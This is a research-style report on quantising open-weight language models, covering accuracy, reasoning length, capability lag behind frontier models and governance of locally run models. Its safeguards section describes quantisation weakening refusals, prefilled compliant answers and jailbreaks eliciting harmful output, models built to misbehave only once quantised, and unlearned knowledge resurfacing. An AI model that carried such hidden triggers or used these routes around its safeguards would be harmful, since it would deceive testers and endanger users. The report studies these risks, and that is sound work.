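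Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, are a harder test of quantisation because an error in one step carries over into the next, and a single answer can take more than 10,000 tokens. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) quantised models that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek's R1. The table shows their results for the 14-billion-parameter version, along with some of Kurt's scores and Lian and colleagues' results on an agent benchmark. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, AIME has problems from a hard American mathematics contest, and LiveCodeBench has competitive programming tasks. BFCL tests whether a model can use software tools correctly over several turns of a conversation.

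| Model | Task | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 63.5 | 62.4 | 62.0 | k-quants | Kurt |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 77.6 | 77.4 | 73.2 | k-quants | Kurt |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.6 | AWQ | Liu and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME | 55.8 | 52.5 | 47.5 | AWQ | Liu and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench | 51.5 | 49.3 | 44.8 | AWQ | Liu and colleagues |
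| Qwen3-4B | BFCL, multi-turn | 52.1 | 50.9 | 31.4 | GPTQ | Lian and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B | BFCL, multi-turn | 55.9 | 54.1 | 47.3 | GPTQ | Lian and colleagues |

At 4 bits, every model in the table keeps at least 94% of its score on every task. At 3 bits, the loss depends heavily on the task. The 14-billion-parameter model still solves almost as many school problems as before, but loses about eight points on the contest problems and seven in programming.

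The agent results are the most worrying for anyone who wants to run a heavily compressed model. At 3 bits, Qwen3-4B loses two fifths of its score. The 30-billion-parameter model loses nearly nine points, although the same method barely lowers its score on Lian and colleagues' mathematics and science questions. An agent has to get many steps right in a row, so small errors plausibly hurt it more. But these results cover only one benchmark and one method, and the test capped reasoning at 4,096 tokens per step, which disadvantages a model that needs more.

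Coding results vary even more. In Lian and colleagues' tests with short programming exercises, Qwen3-4B scored 92% at 16 bits. At 3 bits, it scored 88% with GPTQ but only 41% with AWQ. Their LiveCodeBench scores are hard to use because one 3-bit version of Qwen3-4B scored 34%, more than twice the original's 15%, and rounding would not be expected to improve a model that much. Lian and colleagues also used only 100 questions from most benchmarks, and their AIME test has 30, so one answer there changes the score by more than three percentage points.

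The way a model was trained may also affect how much accuracy it loses. Liu and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for correct answers), lost 15 points on AIME when quantised to 3 bits, while a model of the same size trained to imitate R1 lost 10. They guess that imitation leads to sturdier internal representations, but they compared only one model of each kind, so the difference could have other causes.

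### Longer reasoning

Quantisation can also make a reasoning model write more, which takes extra time. Lian and colleagues counted the reasoning tokens of Qwen3-4B across six benchmarks. With GPTQ, the average length rose by 12% at 4 bits and by 49% at 3 bits, and with AWQ at 3 bits it almost quadrupled. The extra text was more repetitive than the original model's reasoning and more often rechecked steps that the model had already completed.

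Writing more tokens can cancel the speed gained from a smaller file. A 3-bit file is about a quarter smaller than a 4-bit one, so a computer limited by memory bandwidth needs about a quarter less time per token. But the 3-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-4B wrote a third more tokens than the 4-bit version, so it would take about as long to reach an answer, and the answer would be worse. The remaining advantage of 3 bits is lower memory use.

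Researchers disagree about whether 4-bit models also write more. Liu and colleagues and *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reported no real increase in length at 4 bits. Lian and colleagues measured an increase, but it was under 4% for the 30-billion-parameter model with GPTQ, so the disagreement matters little for models of that size. All three found longer reasoning at 3 bits, mostly in small models.

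The extra tokens may contribute to the lower scores. Across 28 combinations of model and quantisation, *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* found that the versions with the largest losses also tended to write the most. The same correlation would arise if quantisation made problems harder for a model and it wrote more as a result.

### Compressing the KV cache

Programs can also quantise the KV cache, which saves the most memory on long texts. With the cache at 4 bits per number, the 32-billion-parameter example model would have room for around 200,000 tokens on an RTX 5090 instead of 53,000.

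Liu and colleagues tested this with the weights left at 16 bits. A 4-bit cache lowered the average score of their 32-billion-parameter model from 74.5 to 74.4, and a 3-bit cache lowered it to 72.3. The result for the 7-billion-parameter version depended on the method. One method lowered the average from 63.3 to 61.6, while another, which had worked very well on the larger models, lowered it to 6.3. The smaller model's keys and values contain a few huge outliers, and the second method couldn't stop them from ruining the scale for all the other numbers, the same problem as in the worked example.

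The long text in these tests was the model's own reasoning. Using a long document is a different task, because the model has to find particular facts among many thousands of tokens that it didn't write. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Lian and colleagues tested this, so a good AIME score with a 4-bit cache is only weak evidence that the model would do well with a 200,000-token file.

### Below 3 bits

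With standard methods, small models become useless at 2 bits. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports results for Llama-3.2-3B as perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text. At 16 bits the model's perplexity was 11.0, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if it had to guess among 11 equally likely tokens. With GPTQ, a standard method, perplexity rose to 12.0 at about 4 bits, 15.2 at about 3 bits and 358 at about 2 bits. A newer method, HPTQ, reached 22.6 at the same size, which is still a heavy loss, but the output of such a model would at least be related to the input.

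Quantisation degrades larger models less. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 2-bit models got stuck in loops, used up their token budget or never finished reasoning. These failures were mild in Qwen3-32B and much worse in Qwen3-8B.

Quantisation-aware training helps most at these low bit widths. *Right On Q* (2026) proposes training the compressed model on its own reasoning, so that it learns to recover from the mistakes it makes. At 2 bits, this beat the best competing method by more than 10 points on average for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The 2-bit Qwen3-4B made this way also scored higher than all the competing 2-bit versions of Qwen3-8B. These results come from the inventors' own tests, and the method requires training hardware. If the results hold up, one group with that hardware could train a 2-bit model once and upload it for everyone else.

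The largest models that run on home computers do so at these low bit widths. The smallest compressed version of Mistral Large 4 has about 1.8 bits per weight, and the smallest version of Kimi K3 has about 1.7. Every model in the tests described here has 32 billion parameters or fewer. Since larger models have lost less at each step, a trillion-parameter model may well remain useful at 2 bits, but that extrapolates across a thirtyfold difference in size. Until someone publishes careful measurements, the fact that such a model runs on a Mac Studio is poor evidence that it keeps the original's abilities.

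### A large model at few bits or a small one at more

People with a fixed amount of memory have to choose between a larger model with fewer bits per weight and a smaller model with more. Liu and colleagues compared a 3-bit model with 32 billion parameters to a 16-bit model with 7 billion. Both take up about 14.5 gigabytes, and the 3-bit model scored around 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

That comparison favours the larger model, because hardly anyone short of memory would run a small model at 16 bits. A fairer comparison uses the 8-bit versions from the same tests. This table gives average scores over all five benchmarks. The 8-bit scores are shown as ranges because Liu and colleagues made those versions with several methods.

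| Approximate size of the weights | Larger model | Smaller model at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 7 GB | 14B at 4 bits: 69.9 | 7B: 62.0–64.2 |
| 14 GB | 32B at 3 bits: 71.3 | 14B: 70.6–72.9 |

The larger model performs much better at 4 bits, but at 3 bits it does about as well as a model less than half its size and would probably run more slowly, because its extra parameters require more computation.

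For agents, a small model may be a better choice than a larger one that is quantised more heavily. In Lian and colleagues' tool-use test, Qwen3-4B at 4 bits, which needs about 2 gigabytes for its weights, scored 50.9%. Qwen3-30B at 3 bits, which needs about 12 gigabytes, scored 47.3%. The larger model scored 54.1% at 4 bits, so it fell behind the smaller one because of the reduction from 4 bits to 3.

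A sensible user would therefore pick the largest model that fits at about 4 bits, and go lower only if no suitable smaller model exists. Four bits is also a reasonable assumption for estimating what a given computer can do. Assuming 16 bits would greatly underestimate the size of the models that fit on it, and an estimate based on 2 bits would probably overstate their capabilities.

### Effects on safeguards

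Quantisation could weaken a model's trained refusals even if it leaves the rest of the model intact. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models with up to 7 billion parameters in a range of formats. In seven of the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the measures of text quality stayed level or improved. The worst case was Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ. Among the llama.cpp formats, no Q4_K_M version changed its refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, as judged by another language model, although one 2-bit version changed by 16.

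The quality measures may have missed real damage. They mostly compare the wording of an answer with a reference, and for Llama-3.2-1B they rose by more than eight points after compression, even though a model doesn't get better by losing three quarters of its bits. If they did miss damage, the drop in refusals could be one effect of a general decline in the model.

Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found smaller effects, which went in both directions. In one test, the models had to continue a compliant answer from its first eight tokens. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of the requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. With Kaya's own labels, the difference was about 19 points, but the margin of error was very wide. In the other test, the models received jailbreak prompts and wrote their answers from the beginning. The 4-bit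 version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no clear change in either test.

Kaya shuffled the rounding errors, or replaced them with random noise of the same size, to test whether any disturbance of the weights would have the same effect. The effects of these changes averaged out to almost nothing. Applying the real errors with the opposite sign tended to shift the model's behaviour in the opposite direction. Refusals therefore depended on the particular errors that a conversion produced, and neither the number of bits nor the loss in prediction quality predicted which versions would change.

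This may explain why the two studies contradict each other on the same model. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B refused 23 points less often than the original, while Kaya's showed no significant change. The refusal rates of their GPTQ versions moved in opposite directions. The two studies used different conversion software and prompts, and Kaya's results suggest that the software alone could make a difference. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes earlier research that found both stronger and weaker refusals after quantisation. The two studies agree on Q4_K_M, the most common home format, where Kaya also found no significant shift in the two cases he tested.

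These losses are at most a minor help to someone who wants harmful answers. Without the eight tokens, the original Qwen2.5-3B almost never complied in Kaya's first test. Supplying them raised its compliance rate to 18%, and quantisation added another six points. Anyone who runs a model locally can write the beginning of its answer, and Kaya points out that they can also remove the safety training directly. The largest losses Kadadekar found come close to the effect of deliberate removal, but they occurred in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, which contain the least knowledge of dangerous subjects.

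Accidental changes matter more for ordinary users and for developers' safety tests, because a company may test the 16-bit model while most people run a 4-bit copy that a stranger made. Quantisation also creates a risk of sabotage. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once quantised, so a check of the original file would find nothing wrong.

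Quantisation may be a bigger problem for unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge rather than withhold it. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that quantised models recovered up to 83% of the material they had supposedly unlearned. This is probably because unlearning often changes each weight only slightly. If it moves a weight from 0.33 to 0.31, both values round to the code 3 at a scale of 0.1, so the 4-bit copy stores the same value it would have stored without unlearning.

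## How far models on consumer hardware trail the best models

A model with about 30 billion parameters fits on one gaming card when compressed to 4 bits per parameter. It keeps nearly all of its ability, but even the uncompressed version trails the best models. Some of these are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights private and sells access. Others have open weights but are too large for a home computer.

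Capability lag is the time between when a capability first appears in any model and when it first appears in a given class of models, such as those that fit on one consumer graphics card. It helps to measure two gaps separately: how far the best open-weight models of any size trail the best closed models, and how much further behind the models that fit on a home machine are.

### Closed models and the largest open ones

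Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. For each day since January, they took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. On average, the open model was 8 points behind, with an uncertainty range of 7 to 11 points. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the gap at three months and about 7 points.

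The four-month figure favors the open models. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in just 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. The index's trend also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes almost seven months.

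The real gap may be larger still. Edwards and Emberson note that closed companies don't always release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions aren't public. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measured this second effect on 17 benchmarks. It recorded when a closed model first crossed each score threshold and when an open model first did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them 4.3 months later. The current lag is 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The lag was shortest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since.

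Part of the difference may come from the testing, because some testers keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies can perform slightly worse than the developer's own. Even so, the result suggests that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of open models.

### Epoch's study of a single gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag for models that fit on one top gaming card. Assuming 4-bit weights and a text of 8,000 tokens, it calculated that the RTX 4090 could hold models of up to 28 billion parameters and the RTX 5090 up to 40 billion. These limits are probably too low for newer models. Epoch set aside about 7 gigabytes for the KV cache, but the 32-billion-parameter example model would need only about 1 gigabyte for the same text at the same precision. If Epoch had set aside 1 gigabyte, the RTX 5090's limit would be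 around 50 billion parameters.

Epoch then drew one trend line through the best scores of small models and another through the best scores of any model, and measured the average time between them.

| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult multiple-choice science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.3 months |
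| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between the answers of two models | 12.4 months |

Epoch summarised the lag as 6 to 12 months, but warned that it may be somewhat longer in real use because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. The table fits that warning, since the longest lag is on LM Arena, which has no answer key to train on. But LM Arena votes also depend on style, and small models were gaining 125 points a year there while the best models gained 80.

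These are averages, and the lag varies widely from one advance to another. On GPQA-Diamond, a 32-billion-parameter model matched the 62% score of OpenAI's o1-mini after little more than four months. In December 2024, o1 scored 75%. No small model in Epoch's data had matched that score when the data ended eight months later, although LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B had come within a point.

### Small models in 2026

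Epoch AI appears not to have published a newer estimate for consumer hardware. Its list of work on the subject up to late November 2026, *Open-weight models*, includes none. The scores of newer models allow some rough updates.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind the Intelligence Index, compared small models with GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. Its *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B equalled GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting and Google's Gemma 4 31B equalled it at the low setting. GPT-5 scores higher when it reasons for longer, so the small models had not caught up with its best performance. Qwen3.5 27B scored 86% on GPQA-Diamond. In Epoch's data, Grok 4 was the first model to reach that level, in July 2025, so the lag was at most nine months.

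The ECI gives a slightly longer lag. A 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored 144.9 in February 2026, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, eleven months earlier. The margin of error is wide, from 141 to 151, or from just below o1's score to just above GPT-5's. Epoch tested a copy hosted by Alibaba, and a 4-bit copy run at home would probably do a little worse.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point below GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have about 28 and 63 times as many parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). When GLM-5.2 came out in June, it equalled the score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). By this index, Qwen3.8 27B was therefore at least five months behind the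 closed models, and perhaps not much more.

The next table splits the distance into the two gaps. The August scores come from slightly different editions of the index. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* gives GLM-5.2 a score of 51, two points below Willison's figure, so the Qwen3.8 27B score in the table is lowered by two points to match The Decoder's edition. Scores are comparable only within a row.

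| Date and index | Leading closed model | Leading open model | Small open model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, ECI | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 156.6 | Kimi K2.5: 148.2 | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B: 144.9 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026, Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4: 57 | GLM-5.1: 51 | Qwen3.5 27B: 42 | Artificial Analysis |
| August 2026, Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5 (June score): 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | Qwen3.8 27B: about 50 | yaroslavvb, The Decoder, Willison |

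The two indices differ on where the larger gap is. On the ECI, the small model is close to the large open models, and all of them are well behind the closed model. On the Intelligence Index, the gap between the small and large open models is larger than the gap between the large open models and the closed ones.

The size of the second gap also depends on the machine. GLM-5.2, quantized to 4 bits, barely fits on a 512-gigabyte Mac Studio, so the owner of one could run the leading open model at home for a few weeks in the summer, until Kimi K3 took the lead in July. The best model that fits on that Mac Studio now scores only one point higher on the index than the best that fits on a gaming card, though the index is not a complete measure of ability.

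Larger models still do better than small ones on tests of factual knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5 27B a score of −42, the 397-billion-parameter version −30, and GPT-5 −10. Small models have less room to store facts, and longer reasoning can't recover a fact that was never stored. Users can make up for some of the missing knowledge by giving the model documents to read, but only if they know which documents matter. But on tasks that take several steps with tools, Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 at the medium setting by 55 to 46.

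Small models also take a long time to reach these scores. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports 28.8 minutes per task at 64 tokens a second, which is roughly 110,000 tokens per task. Based on memory bandwidth, generating that many tokens would take at least 16 minutes on an RTX 5090 and 45 minutes on an M5 Max laptop, plus time to process the prompts. The same page gives the model a score of 20 instead of 52 because the company has since moved to harder tests.

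### What shortens the lag

Better training has done the most to improve small models. Developers now train them on far more text than they used to. Epoch AI found that the amount of training data per active parameter in open models has grown 3.1-fold each year since 2022, and that recent models use 20 times as much as in the standard 2022 recipe for getting the best model from a given training budget. Training a small model for this long costs more than training a larger model to the same quality, but the small model is cheaper to run.

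Small models can also improve through distillation, in which a large model solves many problems and writes out its reasoning, and a small model trains on the resulting text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024. DeepSeek trained a model of the same family and size on R1's output, and it scored 62% in January 2025. Within days of R1's release, people with gaming cards could run this distilled model, which had much of the reasoning ability of R1, a model with 671 billion parameters.

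Distillation makes it harder for a company to keep a capability to itself by withholding the weights. Customers of a closed model can collect its answers and train another model on them, even if the terms of service forbid it.

Small models don't depend on distillation, though. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, came out about six weeks after the distilled model. It scored slightly lower on GPQA-Diamond (59%) but higher on the Intelligence Index (48, compared with 41 for the distilled model).

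Even smaller models have continued to improve. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* listed K2 Horizon 7B at 263 on the company's Progress Index, another combined score, and Gemma 4 31B, which is more than four times as large, at 254.

Better hardware has contributed less. The RTX 5090 raised Epoch's size limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters, but Qwen3.8 27B would also fit on an RTX 4090. An RTX 4090 bought in 2022 can now run far more capable models than it could then.

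This progress is easy to underestimate. In his 2026 talk, Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. About two months after GLM-5.2's release, Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of it on the Intelligence Index. But a small model may take much longer to match GLM-5.2's knowledge.

### What could lengthen it

The largest open models are becoming too large for home computers. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a trillion parameters in July 2025, and its Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion a year later, as Willison noted. If the best open models keep growing at that rate while home machines stay below 512 gigabytes of usable memory, a short lag for open models in general will become weaker evidence that the models people can run at home are close behind.

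High memory prices have a similar effect. The RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500 when Epoch made its estimate, and its price has since more than doubled. Higher prices mainly affect people who need a new machine. They would matter more if models with around 30 billion parameters stopped improving and users had to buy more memory to keep up.

Developers may also stop releasing the weights of their best models. Meta offered Muse Spark, its leading model in April 2026, only through its own services, and later released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Alibaba released the weights of its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, but some businesses that earn more than $50 million a year from it need a separate licence, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The smaller Qwen3.8 27B came with a standard permissive licence.

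If this pattern continues, the gap between closed models and large open ones could widen while small models keep improving, because a company can distil its own closed model into a small open one. The supply of small models also doesn't depend on a single company. The top twelve entries in Artificial Analysis' list come from six developers, and the highest, Nanbeige4.3-33B, isn't from Alibaba or Meta.

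### Why the leaders stay ahead

Home computers may not catch up with data centres, even if small models keep improving this fast. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why. As chips become cheaper and training methods improve, reaching a given level of performance costs less. This has an access effect, because more people can afford that level, and a performance effect, because everyone, including those with the most to spend, gets more from the same budget.

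Suppose the cost of training a model falls from $100 million to $10 million. A group with $10 million can now train it, but a company that still spends $100 million can train a model that would have cost $1 billion before. The company therefore stays ahead and is likely to discover new capabilities first.

Their argument concerns training, but it also applies to running models on a fixed machine. A method that improves a model with 30 billion parameters will often improve one with a trillion. The GPQA-Diamond scores are consistent with this, as small models improved greatly but hardly gained on the best models. Between September 2024 and April 2026, the best score of a small model rose from 47% to 86%, yet the lag at the end was still less than nine months, compared with Epoch's earlier average of 7.4 months. The test will soon stop being informative because scores are approaching the maximum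 of 100%.

Whether the best models' lead protects anyone depends on the type of harm. If attackers and defenders are both searching the same software for flaws, the side with the better model may find them first. But for a task that needs only a fixed amount of skill, such as writing a convincing scam email, the existence of a much better model makes no difference. A weaker model can also be enough for legitimate work. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chooses Qwen3.6 27B for programming, partly because having to supervise it closely helps them keep understanding the code.

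### Time to prepare defences

Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that leading developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities and share what they learn, so that governments can prepare before those capabilities spread. Until a capability spreads, it is available only from companies that can monitor and block their users. Defenders can use that time to find out what the capability makes possible and protect what it threatens.

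In the comparisons from 2026, models that run on a gaming card trail the best models by roughly 5 to 11 months on public benchmarks. Large open models trail by about four months more on private tests than on public ones. If the same is true of small models, their lag would be 9 to 15 months, but nobody seems to have run that comparison. For cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that even the largest open models are four to seven months behind.

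The lag between the best models and those that run on consumer hardware is long enough to repair a known flaw in a web browser, but rarely long enough to replace old equipment in a hospital or to pass a law and enforce it. Defenders also lose some of that time before anyone notices the capability. If testers need three months to recognise a danger and the lag is eight months, defenders have five months to respond.

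An average lag is also a poor basis for planning, because some capabilities will arrive much sooner. O1-mini's capabilities reached consumer hardware almost three months earlier than a seven-month lag would predict. All of these estimates also come from gaps that have already closed. According to the LessWrong post, such data can't show how long today's gaps will last, and a capability that only closed models have now could reach home computers faster or more slowly than earlier ones did.

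Groups that can rent servers don't have to wait for a small model, so the time to prepare for them ends when someone releases a large open model with the capability. That may be months before a model with the same capability can run on a gaming card.

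## Who can run a released model, and at what scale

Some released models can run on home computers, but anyone who needs a model to do an enormous amount of work still needs a data centre. Laws and safety plans for AI have mostly dealt with models that run in data centres. The large-operator assumption is that released weights are useful only there, so publishing them mainly helps organisations that can pay for a data centre, and regulators can find those organisations fairly easily. This was never quite true, and home computers have made it less so.

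### Where the assumption appears

*Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a review of research on models that run on people's own devices, finds that several governments' rules rest on an "often unspoken" assumption that people use AI through a service officials can inspect. China, for example, makes companies that offer AI services screen what their models write, and some of them must file their algorithms with a government agency. China and the EU also require labels on AI-generated content. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home offers no service for officials to inspect and can leave the label off.

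Another of Sokhansanj's examples is less convincing. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties, such as testing and reporting, on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Those duties apply wherever the model later runs, so home computers don't weaken them. The regulatory gap arises later, when someone alters the model or uses it for something the law restricts.

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, calls the wider set of ideas "Big Compute". On this view, powerful models need so much computing power that they will always be few, expensive and easy to track. Kembery explains that regulators find this convenient because they have only a handful of companies to watch, can use the amount of computing used in training as an early warning of what a model can do, and can count or withhold chips because chips are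 physical objects. But these advantages mostly apply to training, which people who download the weights can skip.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that governments can monitor large-scale AI work because it often takes thousands of specialised chips. But they acknowledge that running one copy of a model takes relatively little computing power, so the computers that run it are extremely difficult to find. They add that people can often compress or distil a large model to run on a wider range of hardware. They expect controls on computing to work less well against small deployments, especially once the weights are public.

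Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments need to regulate how companies develop the most powerful models, because rules about use would miss too much. They would also exempt small-scale computing to protect people's privacy, so their proposals would not cover a home computer even if officials knew where it was.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make a recent version of the assumption in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the AI safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. They argue that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Z.ai has an interest in this conclusion because it releases such models. But the framework also recommends stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones,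 which would make it harder for Z.ai to release its models.

The claim fits some models better than others. Few individuals have a machine that can hold Kimi K3, but GLM-5.2 fits on a Mac Studio that costs $22,299, about the price of a car. The claim doesn't cover smaller models like Qwen3.8 27B, which needs only a gaming graphics card.

Assumptions about an attacker's hardware also affect safety tests. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers often don't say what kind of attacker they assume when they assess a model before release. Zhang proposes that they describe each attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Two testers may disagree about whether a model is safe to release only because one assumes an attacker who has to rent a server for a week and the other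 assumes one with a gaming computer and a year of free time.

### What a large operator controls

Large operators charge for their models, keep records, set limits, are legally accountable and can stop the service. The table shows how much of this control remains when people use an open-weight model without going through a large operator.

| Control | Rented server | Host with few rules | Home computer |
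|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Hourly rent | A price per token, which can be very low | The machine, then electricity |
| Records of use | Hours and chips used, but usually not the text | Whatever the host decides to keep | Only what the user saves |
| Limits on use | The number of chips rented | Whatever the host sets | The speed of the machine |
| Someone the law can contact | The cloud company, which has a customer account | The host, and perhaps its customer | The user, if investigators can find them |
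| A way to stop it | Closing the account | Closing the account or the service | Seizing the machine |

Before any harm occurs, only the cost and speed of the machine limit someone who runs a model at home. Police can still trace a fraudster through a bank account or seize a computer, but they usually do so after the harm, and the computer may hold no record of what the person asked the model.

An informal test by Sokhansanj in May 2025 hints at the difference operators make. Nearly all the hosted models refused to write false information about an election. The only partial exception was Mistral's chatbot, which refused for French elections but not American ones. The models on Sokhansanj's laptop generally complied, but most of them refused a request for violent political content. The one that gave detailed instructions was a copy whose maker had removed its safeguards. The local models were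 different models from most of the hosted ones, so the test can't separate the effect of an operator's filters from differences in training.

The lack of oversight also makes it hard to study what people do with local models, as the US public radio station WYSU (2026) reported. Sokhansanj warns that evidence on local misuse is limited and that researchers mostly extrapolate from hosted models. An absence of known misuse is therefore weaker evidence of safety for local models than for a hosted service with good records.

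### Rented servers and permissive hosts

Some of these controls were already weak before home computers could run good models, because people could run downloaded weights on a rented server. The price of the chips gives a rough estimate of the cost. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them can hold GLM-5.2 at 4 bits. Eight H100s cost about $200,000 in early 2025, or about $6 an hour over four years of continuous use. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would need three such servers, for about $17 an hour in total.

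Customers pay more than this, because the owner also has to cover electricity, the rest of the equipment, idle hours and a profit. But even if the rent were three times the cost of the chips, the GLM-5.2 server would cost about $17 an hour and the Kimi K3 servers about $51. A full day's use of Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, would then cost around $1,200. Actual rents may differ from this estimate because of the shortage of AI hardware, but they would have to be many times higher to make a day's use unaffordable for a small criminal group.

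Cloud companies know how much computing each customer uses, since they bill for it. Sastry and colleagues add that training and inference produce different patterns of network traffic, so a company can often tell which one a customer is running. It can't easily tell what the model is writing, because the chips only process very basic instructions and customers expect their work to stay confidential.

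However, renting leaves a trail, and the cloud company can close an account after a complaint. Sastry and colleagues compare this to illegal websites, whose owners often stay anonymous but whose servers the authorities can get shut down. In 2023, a US executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A determined criminal might also use a false identity or choose a provider in a country that ignores complaints.

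Compared with renting a server, running a model at home mainly means that the user needs no customer account and no provider can cut off access. It doesn't save an occasional user any money. At $17 an hour, the price of the 512-gigabyte Mac Studio would pay for about 1,300 hours on the eight-chip server, which would also run the model much faster. The home computer is cheaper for someone who wants to run a model all day for months, or who already owns the machine. Millions of people have a gaming computer or a good laptop that they bought for other reasons.

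Some people don't need their own hardware, because a few companies host models without the usual safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, describes one that charges $0.20 per million input tokens for access to an "uncensored" model, meaning one whose maker has deliberately removed its trained refusals. Such offers seem to be uncommon. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), another study by Sokhansanj, found only one uncensored model among the 529 that the marketplace OpenRouter offered in October 2025. But customers need only one such host. Unlike a home computer, the host can log their requests and has to comply with court orders.

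### One person alters a model, many download it

Running a model takes much less skill than changing it. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made software.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single server with public tools.
- Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build agents around it.
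- Well-resourced actors have money, data, computing power and expertise comparable to those of the original developer.

Tse and colleagues consider the interaction between these tiers more important than any one of them. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run without understanding how the team made it. This weakens Tse and colleagues' claim that the risk from the largest models lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because expensive hardware limits who can make the first altered copy, but anyone with enough memory to run the model can use that copy.

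Compression works the same way, since most people who run a 4-bit model at home downloaded a file that someone else had quantised.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched Hugging Face for models altered to remove their safeguards. It looked for telltale words in names and descriptions and found 8,608 repositories, the pages from which people download models. The search terms included "roleplay", so the total probably includes some models made for fiction that still have their safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on the site. Hugging Face had marked only about a sixth of the uncensored models as not suitable for all audiences.

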